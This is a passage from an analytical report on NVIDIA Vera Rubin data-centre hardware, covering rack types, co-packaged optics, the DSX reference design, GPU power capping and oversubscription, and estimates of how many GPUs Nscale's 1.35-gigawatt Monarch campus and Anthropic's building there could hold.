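Copper cables can carry a signal only a few metres at these speeds, so longer links use light. A plug-in module at the front of the switch, called a transceiver, usually converts between electrical signals and light. The electrical signal weakens as it crosses the circuit board to the module, which uses power to restore it. NVIDIA now offers switches with *co-packaged optics*, which put the converters beside the switch chip.

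In March 2026, NVIDIA claimed that its new switches had up to five times the optical power efficiency and ten times the resilience of plug-in transceivers, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*. Tom's Hardware reported the same numbers as gains over earlier Spectrum-X switches. By the end of May the switches were in production, and NVIDIA (2026) advertised five times better power efficiency, five times longer uptime and 1.3 times faster deployment. Resilience and uptime can measure different things, so the drop from ten to five isn't necessarily a weaker claim. NVIDIA defined neither term, so the resilience and uptime figures aren't much use for planning.

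Built-in optics cut the power used by the switches' optical modules fivefold, but the saving across the data centre is much smaller. In a two-layer network, each GPU's share of the cables needs eight 800-gigabit modules, six in switches and two in network cards. If each module draws 15 watts, replacing the six in the switches with built-in optics cuts their draw from 90 watts to 18. Across a rack's 72 GPUs, that saves 5.2 kilowatts, just over 2% of the rack's maximum power. This is useful on a large site, where it would free enough power for roughly two extra racks for every hundred.

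Reliability may matter more. The 112 racks in the training example would need about 48,000 switch modules. If each failed once a century on average, the site would still have more than one failure a day. A tenfold improvement in reliability would cut that to about one a week. The drawback is that a fault in built-in optics may mean replacing a much larger part, while a technician can swap a plug-in module in minutes.

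NVIDIA named CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters of these switches. It did not include Nscale in that list, but in the same release it listed Nscale among the cloud companies adopting the encrypted computing that protects a customer's models from the operator.

### The other racks in a POD

NVIDIA's standard building block is the Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. Each NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so only 16 of the 40 racks are NVL72s. The other 24 are of four types, and NVIDIA's description of the POD doesn't give a separate count for any type.

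The number of Groq racks can be estimated from the POD's total bandwidth between chips, which NVIDIA gives as 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) per second. Sixteen NVL72 racks supply about 4,200 terabytes per second at the NVLink speed NVIDIA was then advertising. Each Groq rack supplies 640 terabytes per second, so the rest would come from nine racks, or ten with generous rounding.

| Rack | Main contents | Job | Number in the POD |
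|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | Training and running models | 16 |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 LPUs | Writing tokens very quickly | 9 or 10 (estimate) |
| Vera CPU | 256 CPUs | Running and testing programs | } |
| BlueField-4 STX | Storage processors and drives | Holding conversation memory | } 14 or 15 together (estimate) |
| Spectrum-6 SPX | Network switches | Joining all the racks | } |

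The CPU racks run the programs that AI agents write. During training, a model may attempt thousands of coding tasks at once, and each attempt needs its own isolated environment where the program can run and fail safely. NVIDIA advertises more than 22,500 environments per rack. With 256 CPUs of 88 cores each, that is one environment per core.

An LPU, or language processing unit, is a chip built only to run models. NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license the chip company Groq's technology and hire most of its staff, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. Each LPU has just 500 megabytes of memory, but that memory is fast because it is on the chip. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) lists its bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, nearly seven times the 22 that NVIDIA then listed for a Rubin GPU's memory, while Tom's Hardware lists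 about 80.

GPUs and LPUs can share the work of every layer in a model. Patel and colleagues describe how the GPUs read the record of the conversation, which needs a lot of memory, while the LPUs hold the experts and do their arithmetic. The token's data then return to the GPUs for the next layer. The data travel between the chips over Spectrum-X Ethernet, so a site with Groq racks needs some Ethernet even if its GPUs use InfiniBand. In the 60-layer model from the NVL72 example, each token would cross that network twice per layer, or 120 times. To keep both chips busy, the software splits the users into small groups and works on one group while another's data are in transit.

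Ten LPX racks hold only 1.28 terabytes of LPU memory between them, and the first Groq 3 chips do not support NVFP4. At one byte per weight, ten racks can hold slightly more than a trillion weights, and the two-trillion-weight model in that example would need sixteen. NVIDIA claims up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell for the combination. Patel and colleagues think LPUs on their own are uneconomical for serving large numbers of users, and see their value in serving customers who will pay extra for speed. A site used mainly for training would have little reason to buy them. Analysts, including those at Creative Strategies in *NVIDIA Is Expanding the AI Factory and Narrowing the Competitive Window*, do not yet know how many Groq and CPU racks customers will order with each group of NVL72s.

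BlueField-4 is a processor that handles storage, encryption and the separation of customers' traffic so that the main CPUs and GPUs don't have to. Every NVL72 compute tray has one, though Patel and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies can install their own card instead.

In the STX racks, BlueField-4 manages storage for conversation memory, the model's record of earlier tokens. A conversation of 400,000 tokens took up 40 gigabytes in the earlier example. While an agent waits ten minutes for a program to finish, those 40 gigabytes sit idle in the most expensive memory in the building. The system can move them to an STX rack and bring them back through one 800-gigabit link in 0.4 seconds, so the GPUs don't have to reprocess all 400,000 tokens. NVIDIA claims up to five times as many tokens per second as with traditional storage. That gain depends on how often users return to long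 conversations, and short, unrelated questions would benefit little.

### How much power goes to racks without Rubin GPUs

All these racks draw on the same electricity supply as the NVL72s, so dividing a site's IT load by the power of one NVL72 rack overstates the number of NVL72s. NVIDIA's detailed reference design would probably show how much power to subtract for the other racks, but only members of its partner network can see it. Public documents give a rough estimate.

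The clearest breakdown of power between GPU racks and other racks is for the previous generation, the GB300. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Yang, 2025) lists a small installation in which 8 GPU racks draw 1.1 megawatts and 10 other racks draw 0.15 megawatts, or 12% of the total. In the largest installation, 130 other racks draw 10% of the power. More than half the racks contain no GPUs, but they draw only about 15 kilowatts each.

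Siemens's design for Vera Rubin provides about 103 megawatts of IT load for 32 units, or about 3.2 megawatts each. If each unit has 16 NVL72 racks, as in NVIDIA's example site, running them all at the full 227 kilowatts per rack would take 3.6 megawatts, which is more than the unit has. At the lower setting of 187 kilowatts, the racks would take 3.0 megawatts, leaving about 7% of the unit's power for everything else.

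Supermicro allows more power, with 5 megawatts for 16 NVL72 racks. Mitchell lists the 12 racks that support them: six for networking, four for ordinary storage and two for conversation memory. When the NVL72s run at full power, up to 27% of the 5 megawatts is left for the supporting racks. They probably use less than that, because the allowance probably includes spare capacity and may include cooling.

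| Design | NVL72 racks | Other racks | Power outside the NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, small GB300 installation | 8 | 10 | 12% |
| Yang, large GB300 installation | 128 | 130 | 10% |
| Siemens, one unit | 16 (assumed) | not stated | about 7% |
| Supermicro, one unit | 16 | 12 | at most 27% |
| NVIDIA POD | 16 | 24 | not stated |

Similarly, the central network, storage and shared services at NVIDIA's example site account for 22.8 of its 262.8 megawatts, or 9%. But those figures include cooling equipment, and the support racks near the GPUs are counted as part of the computing load.

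A tenth is therefore a reasonable planning figure for the share of power used outside the NVL72 racks at a Vera Rubin site without Groq LPX racks. The share would be much higher with them. NVIDIA built all five rack types to fit the same power and cooling limits, but its description of the POD does not give the LPX rack's actual draw. If ten LPX racks each used half as much power as an NVL72, they would add 1.1 megawatts to the 3.6 megawatts for the GPU racks, and the share outside the NVL72 racks would exceed a quarter.

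No such breakdown appears to be public for Monarch, and the choice of supporting racks depends heavily on how the customer uses the site. If the 1.35 gigawatts is IT load, a tenth of it (135 megawatts) could run nearly 600 NVL72 racks at full power.

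## What does the DSX reference design prescribe?

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory reference design is a plan for a building that can power, cool and control these racks. A *reference design* is a set of drawings, specifications and working practices that a builder can copy or adapt. This one comes with software and computer models of other manufacturers' equipment.

The DSX reference design is closer to a recommendation than a requirement. NVIDIA lets builders choose the parts that suit them and doesn't require a building full of its products. A data centre could use the recommended electrical layout without the software, or the software in a building with a completely different design, and its owner could still truthfully say it uses DSX.

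NVIDIA's public overview describes the main design choices and draws on version 2.0 of the design guide. That version is dated 19 August 2026, five months after Nscale promised to build Monarch to the DSX design. NVIDIA has also added new software since then, so "built to DSX" may mean something different by the time the first racks arrive.

### The design and its simulated copy

In March 2026, NVIDIA released the DSX reference design and the similarly named Omniverse DSX Blueprint. The reference design describes the physical data centre, from racks and networks to pumps and transformers. The Blueprint is a software framework for making a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a data centre that engineers can test before construction and keep using afterwards.

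Engineers assemble a digital twin from models of individual pieces of equipment. A model of a pump includes its shape and its behaviour, such as how much liquid it moves at each speed. NVIDIA says that Eaton, Schneider Electric, Siemens, Trane Technologies and Vertiv supply models of their generators, electrical equipment and cooling systems. An engineer could simulate switching off a pump on a hot day and see which racks overheat. Another tool, DSX Air, simulates the network and its software, and the neocloud CoreWeave uses it to rehearse operations before the hardware arrives.

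A digital twin's usefulness depends on the quality of its models. In March, the engineering software company Cadence was adding a model of a GB300 rack to its product and was still working with NVIDIA on modelling Vera Rubin.

### What each piece of software does

| Part | Job | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| DSX Max-Q | Getting the most computing from a fixed amount of power | March 2026 |
| DSX Flex | Turning requests from the electricity grid into a power target for the site | March 2026 |
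| DSX Exchange | Carrying signals between the computers and the building's power and cooling equipment | March 2026 |
| DSX Sim | Simulating the site, including the digital twin | March 2026 |
| DSX OS | Preparing servers, scheduling jobs and finding faulty GPUs | May 2026 |
| DSX MaxLPS | Fitting more GPUs into a fixed amount of power through software, efficient settings and warm-liquid cooling | May 2026 |

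MaxQ is the lower of the two standard power settings for a GPU, while DSX Max-Q is software for managing power across a whole site. NVIDIA (2026) left DSX Max-Q out of its list of DSX parts at the end of May. The list instead included MaxLPS, which does much the same job and seems to have replaced it. MaxLPS stands for Maximum Land Power Shell, after the land, power supply and building that limit a site's size.

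Three of the parts can work together to reduce a site's power use on request. Suppose a utility asks a data centre to use 20 megawatts less for two hours on a hot evening. DSX Flex turns the request into a power target with a time limit, and DSX Exchange passes it on. Dynamic Power Software, the program at the centre of MaxLPS, then lowers the power limits of individual GPUs until the site meets the target.

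This program runs even without a request from the grid operator. Every few seconds it reads how much power the GPUs are using, finds racks that are using less than their allowance and reassigns the surplus to other racks. It sends each new limit to a small management chip in the server. This process is too slow to catch spikes that last milliseconds, so NVIDIA leaves those to the hardware and electrical protection. The customer's scheduler still decides where jobs run.

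DSX OS is a collection of programs rather than a conventional operating system. NVIDIA lists one that prepares servers for new customers, one that assigns GPUs to jobs, and one that detects faulty GPUs and starts repairs. These would save a young neocloud a lot of programming, but a large AI developer that rents whole buildings probably has its own versions of several.

### From the power line to the chips

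In NVIDIA's layout, electricity arrives from the grid at more than 100,000 volts. Transformers reduce it to 34,500 volts for distribution around the site and to 480 volts inside the building. Generators and large batteries, if the site has them, connect at the 34,500-volt stage. A site with its own power plant could therefore use the same layout from that stage onwards.

The design provides backup power for the central network but not for the GPU racks. Batteries keep the network running until standby generators start, with a target of 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. If the racks lose power, a training job stops and has to restart from its last saved copy. Backing up the GPUs would be expensive because they use most of the site's power, but without backup they depend more on a steady supply.

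The overview rates the Vera Rubin NVL72 cabinet at 330 kilowatts, far above the rack's 227-kilowatt maximum. This is probably because NVIDIA plans the rack's four 110-kilowatt power shelves so that any three, which together supply 330 kilowatts, can carry the full load. A planner who divided a site's power by 330 kilowatts would count almost a third too few racks.

Some engineers want to go further and supply racks with direct current at 800 volts. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, reports that such systems are becoming more common because they reduce current, copper use and conversion losses. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so a 227-kilowatt rack that needs about 4,500 amperes at 50 volts would need only about 280 at 800 volts.

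The standard NVL72 doesn't use 800-volt distribution. Its power shelves take alternating current, and NVIDIA's public overview describes alternating current down to 480 volts. A site that chose 800 volts would need different shelves or another conversion stage. The argument for 800 volts is stronger for future racks, because a rack that drew a megawatt would need 20,000 amperes at 50 volts.

The design cools the racks with two separate liquid loops. The first runs through the racks and passes its heat to the second in a *coolant distribution unit*, a heat exchanger with pumps. The second carries the heat outside to dry coolers, which are large fan-cooled radiators that don't evaporate water. NVIDIA keeps chillers in the design for hot weather, and a lower-temperature loop serves the equipment that still needs cold air.

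The design calls for at least 1.5 litres per minute for each kilowatt of heat, or 5.7 litres per second for a rack at full power. At that flow, the liquid would warm by only about 10°C. The small rise is gentler on the chips, but moving that much liquid requires larger pumps and pipes.

NVIDIA advises sizing the equipment near each rack for the rack's higher power setting, but the building's water loop only for the lower one. Any single rack can then run at full power, but the racks in a hall can't all do so at once. The software has to keep their total power within the limit.

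### How a lower limit can raise total output

A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment can power 396 NVL72 racks and their supporting racks. Each NVL72 rack can draw 227 kilowatts, and its share of the supporting racks adds about 25, for a total of about 252.

If the operator lowers the limit on each GPU from 2,300 watts to 1,800, the rack's maximum falls to 187 kilowatts. The supporting equipment still needs 25 kilowatts per rack, which brings the total to 212. At that level, 471 racks fit, 19% more than at the higher limit.

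Every rack now runs slower, but probably only slightly. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so the last few per cent of speed use a disproportionate amount of power. Memory and network speeds may not fall at all under a moderate power limit.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta made this choice for a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. In simulations of large training jobs, lowering the power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 slowed each GPU by 5%, and lowering it to 900 slowed each by 12%. Those are power cuts of 17% and 25%. Going from 2,300 to 1,800 watts on Rubin is a 22% cut, so a slowdown of about 9% is a fair guess.

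The total is the number of racks multiplied by the speed of each:

471 × 0.91 ≈ 429

That equals the output of 429 racks at full power, or 8% more than the original 396. If each rack lost 16% of its speed, the gain would disappear.

The operator has to buy 19% more racks to get the extra output. That is nearly $1 billion of extra hardware at this site, based on measuredai's estimate of roughly $50 billion for a gigawatt of servers. Capping makes sense when a company can buy more chips but can't get more power, which Ardestani and colleagues describe as the normal situation for large AI developers.

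An operator can fit in still more racks by *oversubscription*, installing equipment that could draw more power than the site has and relying on it not to peak all at once. In NVIDIA's illustration of MaxLPS, one megawatt of site power supports 400 GPUs after a 10% allowance for cooling and losses. That is about 164 kilowatts per rack, well below even the lower setting.

| 100 MW of IT load | Full power | Capped at 1,800 W per GPU | Oversubscribed |
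|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power per rack, with support | 252 kW | 212 kW | 189 kW |
| Racks | 396 | 471 | 529 |
| Rubin GPUs | 28,512 | 33,912 | 38,088 |
| Speed of each rack | 100% | about 91% | depends on the work |
| Total output | 100% | about 108% | at most 134% |

Running all 529 racks at full power would take 133 megawatts, so the software would have to limit each GPU to around 1,470 watts, or 64% of its maximum. Meta's GB200s lost 15% of their memory speed at two thirds of their maximum power. If each rack ran at less than 81% of its full speed, the site would do less work than it would with 471 capped racks.

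Whether that happens depends mostly on the customer's workload. *Lit Silicon* (2025) reports that training uses nearly all the power set aside for it, while inference leaves much more room for oversubscription. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a field trial on 256 GPUs in Phoenix in which moderate power limits slowed early-stage training more than inference.

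Inference can leave much of a data centre's power supply unused. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) modelled a row of racks from an older NVIDIA generation with a 600-kilowatt supply. Planning for each rack's maximum power allowed only 23 racks, but their combined peak under a realistic pattern of requests was about 250 kilowatts, so more than twice as many would have fitted. This result assumes that racks are rarely busy at the same time, and a surge of requests across the whole site would reduce the benefit.

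Below a certain point, lowering the power limit also slows the cards sharply. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Blackwell cards served a single user at the same speed with limits of 600, 500 and 400 watts, but at a third of that speed with a limit of 300 watts.

### NVIDIA's claims and the tests behind them

NVIDIA announced that DSX Max-Q would allow 30% more AI equipment in a data centre with fixed power. By the end of May it was claiming that MaxLPS would allow up to 40% more GPUs. Both figures count equipment rather than the work it does, and the worked example shows how much the increases in each can differ.

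| Claim | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more equipment, DSX Max-Q (NVIDIA) | A site with the same power, at an unstated rack setting | None published with the claim |
| Up to 40% more GPUs, MaxLPS (NVIDIA) | Racks at the highest power setting | A projection for Vera Rubin, supported by inference tests |
| About 10% more compute, Phaidra's cooling agent (NVIDIA) | Unstated | None published with the claim |
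| About 14% more training output, Meta (Ardestani and colleagues) | The same site with every GPU at 1,200 W | Simulations, then measurements in a working data centre |

The 40% gain holds only when compared with the highest power setting. At that setting, 227 kilowatts per rack, NVIDIA's one megawatt would support 288 GPUs, and 400 is 39% more. At the lower setting of 187 kilowatts, it would support about 350, so a builder who already planned to use that setting would gain only about 14%.

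NVIDIA tested MaxLPS on a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1, an older model. MaxLPS cut the power reserved for the rack from 136 kilowatts to 101 without reducing output, which would allow 35% more racks on the same power. On a GB200 rack running a different model, it cut the reserved power from 125 kilowatts to 90. NVIDIA doesn't explain why the starting figure for Vera Rubin, 136 kilowatts, is only 60% of the rack's maximum. The tests used inference, the easier case, and NVIDIA still describes its Vera Rubin testing as in progress.

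Customers can try the software by following NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot*, which compares three unmanaged racks with four managed ones that share the same power. NVIDIA warns that this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of moving power around from the benefit of giving each rack less, and that 40% is only a starting point for experiments. Also testing four racks with fixed, lower power limits would separate the two benefits.

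Tests by others suggest the software can help, though by less than the headline figures. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) compared power settings on a single Blackwell server. The manufacturer's ready-made profile produced 11% to 12% more tokens per megawatt of planned power while meeting response-time targets, and the paper's own method produced 18% to 22% more. For older kinds of computing, *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites oversubscription gains of 9% to 25% at Google and a rise from about 6% to 12% at Microsoft's Azure.

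In *nvPAX*, Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky (2026) simulated a power-sharing method developed at NVIDIA, using records from more than 12,000 GPUs in a working data centre. On average, the method could supply 98.92% of the power the GPUs requested. The simulation didn't measure how fast the jobs would have run.

Meta's experience is the best guide to full-scale operation. Meta set the limit at 960 watts, which let it plan for about 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000, though network limits and other constraints kept the actual number near 83,000. Ardestani and colleagues report a 10% gain in training output. Meta then found from measurements that it could safely raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which added about 2%. Software that adjusts limits during operation added another 2%.

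That software averages power readings over seven seconds and starts to lower GPU limits when a piece of electrical equipment nears 97% of its capacity. It spreads the reduction across all the GPUs in a training job where possible, since one slow GPU keeps the rest waiting. A server that loses contact with the controller returns to a safe limit by itself. Even so, 5% to 10% of Meta's power was hard to use, because some switchboards were nearly full while others had spare capacity.

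Phaidra's claimed 10% gain in compute comes from cooling. An ordinary controller reacts only after the temperature has changed, so operators keep the liquid colder than necessary. Phaidra's agent tries to predict the heat from power readings and avoid sudden peaks in cooling. In NVIDIA's example budget for a 100-megawatt site, 60 megawatts go to AI work and 20 to the building's overhead. Ten per cent more compute would take at least 6 of those 20 megawatts. At a site where cooling and losses add only 10% to the IT load, as in NVIDIA's MaxLPS illustration, the same gain would require all of the overhead power. The claim is more plausible for sites that reserve a lot of power for cooling peaks.

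NVIDIA's example site relies on the MaxLPS layout, which puts 24 units of 16 GPU racks in each hall, compared with 18 units in the ordinary layout. Its four halls hold 96 units, or 1,536 GPU racks. They share 240 megawatts, which is only 156 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and supporting equipment. Estimating Monarch's hardware by scaling up this example assumes that oversubscription will work there too.

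### What the design would mean at Monarch

Nscale uses the DSX software and also contributes to the design. In May, NVIDIA named Nscale one of eight cloud companies deploying DSX Sim, MaxLPS and DSX OS. That list doesn't mention Monarch, but it's the best public indication of which parts Nscale would use there.

NVIDIA built DSX Flex for sites that exchange power or services with a grid, but Monarch would start without a grid connection. A week after the Monarch announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said that Nscale's energy division would join five power companies in a project built around DSX Flex. Daniel Shapiro, the division's chief power and energy officer, promised that Monarch would supply electricity on the grid's busiest days "when we're interconnected", but gave no date for the connection. According to the release, a permanently isolated power plant can sit underused and raise the long-term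 cost of each token, so NVIDIA evidently sees isolation as temporary.

Some of DSX Flex would still be useful in that stage, because it can coordinate computing with on-site generators and batteries. If a generator failed, no utility would make up the difference, so the campus would have to reduce its load or find power elsewhere. Software that adjusts GPUs every few seconds would respond too slowly at first, so batteries or spare generators would have to supply the missing power immediately. NVIDIA's *BESS Self-Qualification Guidelines* (2026), a procedure for testing large batteries, covers sites that run on their own generators. The public design treats such batteries as optional and leaves their size to each project.

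MaxLPS suits Monarch better than Flex does, because it works without a grid connection and an isolated site has a hard limit on its power. But NVIDIA still classes the power software as a developer preview, which customers shouldn't use in production except in an authorised collaboration. Nscale doesn't need a finished version until late 2027. It has less time to decide on the building, because NVIDIA advises operators to provide space, cooling and network for every rack they might eventually add, even if they leave some positions empty at first.

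The customer would also have to agree. Sivan and colleagues note that cloud contracts can guarantee a minimum amount of power or let a customer refuse this kind of sharing. At Monarch, Nscale would gain from fitting more racks into its power supply, while any slowdown would fall on the customer. A developer that planned to train models there would have good reason to insist on guaranteed power for each rack, which would reduce the number of racks Nscale could install.

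## How much hardware does 1.35 gigawatts imply?

The best available estimate for the full 1.35 gigawatts is about 430,000 Rubin GPUs in nearly 6,000 racks. The GPU count comes from Aker's notice of 16 March 2026, and The Next Web repeated it the next day. Aker's chief executive sits on Nscale's board, so the number probably came from Nscale. Data Centre Review was still quoting it in August, after Microsoft had left and the deal it described had ended.

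The Next Web did not explain the figure, but the arithmetic gives a strong hint:

430,000 GPUs ÷ 72 per rack ≈ 5,970 racks

1,350,000 kilowatts ÷ 5,970 racks ≈ 226 kilowatts per rack

226 kilowatts ÷ 72 GPUs ≈ 3.14 kilowatts per GPU

NVIDIA lists the NVL72 rack at 227 kilowatts at its higher power setting. Dividing 1.35 gigawatts by 227 kilowatts gives 5,947 racks, or 428,000 GPUs, which rounds to 430,000. The simplest explanation for the 430,000 figure is that someone divided the announced power by the rack's maximum draw. This calculation leaves no power for the network, storage and CPU racks, which need about a tenth of it.

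The same number also works if the racks run at the lower setting of 187 kilowatts, which leaves 39 kilowatts per rack. The supporting racks would take about 25 of those, and the other 14 could be spare capacity or part of the power for cooling.

### Power per GPU at Nscale's other sites

Nscale's other contracts give some idea of what it includes in its megawatts.

| Contract | Power | GPUs | Power per GPU | Power per 72 GPUs |
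|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft letter, Monarch | 1,350 MW | 430,000 Rubin | 3.14 kW | 226 kW |
| Microsoft, Sines in Portugal | 200 MW | over 66,000 Rubin | at most 3.03 kW | at most 218 kW |
| Microsoft, Texas | 240 MW | 104,000 GB300 | 2.31 kW | 166 kW |

The Texas figures, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported when Microsoft signed, are the most useful because they are for a rack with a settled rating. A GB300 rack is rated at 135 kilowatts, so Nscale allowed 23% more power than the GPU racks need. The same margin at Monarch would mean a Vera Rubin rack of about 184 kilowatts, very close to the lower setting. However, a GB300 rack can peak at 155 kilowatts, which would reduce the Texas margin to 7% and put the matching Vera Rubin rack at 211 kilowatts. The comparison suggests that Nscale's megawatts cover more than the GPU racks, but it doesn't show how much more.

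The Portuguese figures are weaker evidence because Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* describes an agreement that includes the GPUs and a second, 200-megawatt building, but does not state that all the GPUs will be in that building.

### The two readings of 1.35 gigawatts

Starting from the power instead of the GPU count gives a wider range. measuredai assumed that each rack needs 180 to 220 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.35 gigawatts could run about 6,100 to 7,500 racks, or 440,000 to 540,000 GPUs, if all of it went to the racks. measuredai published nearly the same range, 6,000 to 7,500 racks, but said the advertised capacity also had to cover cooling and distribution. The top of its range leaves no power for either, because 7,500 racks at 180 kilowatts use exactly 1.35 gigawatts.

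NVIDIA's two power settings are a firmer basis for the calculation. The second and third rows of the table add 25 kilowatts per rack for supporting equipment. The third row also adds 20% to the IT load for cooling and electrical losses, as in the invented data centre described earlier.

| What the 1.35 GW covers | Racks at 227 kW | Racks at 187 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks only | 5,950 (428,000 GPUs) | 7,220 (520,000 GPUs) |
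| All computing equipment (IT load) | 5,360 (386,000 GPUs) | 6,370 (458,000 GPUs) |
| The whole site, with cooling and losses | 4,460 (321,000 GPUs) | 5,310 (382,000 GPUs) |

The highest count is about 60% above the lowest. The interpretation of "1.35 gigawatts" affects the count more than the power setting does. Going from the bottom row to the top adds about a third to the count, while choosing the lower power setting adds about a fifth.

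The plans for the site suggest that the 1.35 gigawatts is IT load. Working from the state air permit, measuredai puts site peak demand at about 1.8 gigawatts, or 600 megawatts for each of the three buildings. Anthropic is taking about 460 megawatts of computing in one of them. If the 1.35 gigawatts already included cooling and losses, about 450 megawatts of the site's peak demand would have no obvious purpose. Even as overhead on top of the IT load, that is a lot for buildings full of liquid-cooled racks. It adds a third to the IT load, while NVIDIA allows only a tenth in its own illustration. The permit figures probably include a margin for the hottest days, and perhaps some computing equipment that Nscale doesn't sell as capacity.

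On that reading, the campus would have between 386,000 and 458,000 GPUs. Aker's figure of 430,000 is within that range and would require each rack to use about 201 kilowatts. An operator could keep racks to that power by limiting each GPU to slightly less than 2,000 watts, which is between NVIDIA's two standard settings. If its customer agreed, Nscale could fit more racks by assuming that they won't all draw peak power at the same time.

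The estimate assumes that Nscale fills all three buildings with Vera Rubin racks, but Nscale's March release allowed for later systems, which may have fewer GPUs that each use more power.

### How many GPUs Anthropic's building would hold

Anthropic's share of the GPUs can be estimated from the power of its building or from the growth in Nscale's order book, since reports on the prospectus don't give it directly. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives about 460 megawatts for Anthropic, but a GPU count only for Nscale as a whole.

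At the March ratio of 3.14 kilowatts per GPU, 460 megawatts would supply about 147,000 GPUs in 2,035 racks. The table's IT load row gives 131,000 to 156,000 GPUs for a building of that size.

Nscale's order book at first appears to give a higher figure. Shortly before the Anthropic deal, Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract, including 194,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. That total was well below 430,000, so Nscale had not counted Microsoft's letter for Monarch. By 31 August the total had risen by 172,000 to 461,000. Anthropic could account for at most that increase, unless Nscale lost other orders in the same weeks.

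Both totals include machines that were already running. Nscale labels the 461,000 GPUs "active and contracted", and ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) also counts the 25,000 GPUs then in operation as part of that figure, although Deutscher describes the 461,000 as an addition to them. The Next Web gives Nscale's capacity before the deal as 831 megawatts "today", but ServerNews reports that the company's five working sites had a combined 55 megawatts at the end of August. Nearly all of the 831 megawatts must have been under contract and not yet built.

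Nscale's contracted power and contract value rose over the same period, and they show that Anthropic was not the only new business:

| | Before the Anthropic deal | 31 August 2026 | Increase | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 831 MW | 1,370 MW | 539 MW | about 460 MW (85%) |
| Contract value | about $51 billion | $103.4 billion | about $52 billion | up to $44.6 billion (85%) |
| GPUs | 289,000 | 461,000 | 172,000 | 147,000, if also 85% |

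EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) is the source for the later power and value figures. Power rose by 3.13 kilowatts per additional GPU, almost exactly the March ratio. Nscale may convert power into GPUs at a fixed ratio, in which case the two figures aren't independent evidence. Contract value is a better check because it depends on prices, and by that measure Anthropic's share of the increase is also 85%.

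That leaves about 25,000 GPUs for other customers. One candidate is the robot maker Figure. Nscale (2026) announced on 3 September that it might supply Figure with up to 100,000 GPUs on the Vera Rubin platform in Barstow, Texas. The full order would need about 314 megawatts at the March ratio, but only 79 megawatts of the increase remain after Anthropic. Figure's initial commitment of $3.5 billion could fit, but only if the companies signed before the end of August. Some other contracts certainly exist, because Rijo reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion, leaving at least $15 billion for others.

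The total of 461,000 does not appear to include Monarch's other buildings. ServerNews found the same number in the November version of the prospectus, although Anthropic had by then started negotiating for the second building. 杨's *英伟达支持的Nscale IPO前景获提振*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the second building would also provide 460 megawatts with Vera Rubin chips. Three buildings of that size would total 1.38 gigawatts, close enough to 1.35 to suggest that the original plan was for three equal parts.

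A single building would hold 147,000 GPUs, slightly more than the 131,072 that two layers of NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switches can connect. Anthropic would need to add a third layer or divide the building between separate networks. Those networks could naturally follow the layout of each building, which measuredai describes as an H with four wings around a central core. Each wing would hold about 500 racks and 37,000 GPUs.

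Floor space is unlikely to limit the number of racks. Each building has about 1.7 million square feet of built area, or more than 800 square feet (about 78 square metres) for each Vera Rubin rack. Most of that space would go to corridors, pumps, electrical equipment and supporting racks, but there should be room for extra racks if there is enough power for them.

### Memory and speed of the whole campus

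Each total below is NVIDIA's current figure for one GPU multiplied by the estimated number of GPUs. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettaflop is a million petaflops, or 10²¹ operations per second.

| | Anthropic's building | All three buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 147,000 | 430,000 |
| Vera CPUs | 73,500 | 215,000 |
| GPU memory | 42 petabytes | 124 petabytes |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 2.8 exabytes/s | 8.3 exabytes/s |
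| NVFP4 inference, with sparsity | 7.4 zettaflops | 21.5 zettaflops |
| NVFP4 training, no sparsity | 5.1 zettaflops | 15.1 zettaflops |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | 2.6 zettaflops | 7.5 zettaflops |
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 0.6 zettaflops | 1.7 zettaflops |

The same machines could therefore be advertised at 21.5 zettaflops or at 1.7. A comparison between Monarch and another site is fair only if both figures use the same number format and treat sparsity the same way. The uncertainty in the GPU count, which ranges from 386,000 to 458,000, has a much smaller effect, lowering each total by up to 10% or raising it by up to 7%.

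The CPUs would add as much as 322 petabytes of slower memory, or about 167 petabytes if NVIDIA ships the racks with the smaller memory modules that some analysts expect.

The racks' memory adds up to 124 petabytes, but no program can use it as one pool because the network between racks is 7.5 times slower than NVLink. Counting racks is more helpful for running models. In the earlier example, one rack held 440 conversations of 400,000 tokens each, so nearly 6,000 racks could hold about 2.6 million at once. A real service would handle fewer because it would keep some racks in reserve and the others would not all be full at the same time.

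### How long a very large training run would take

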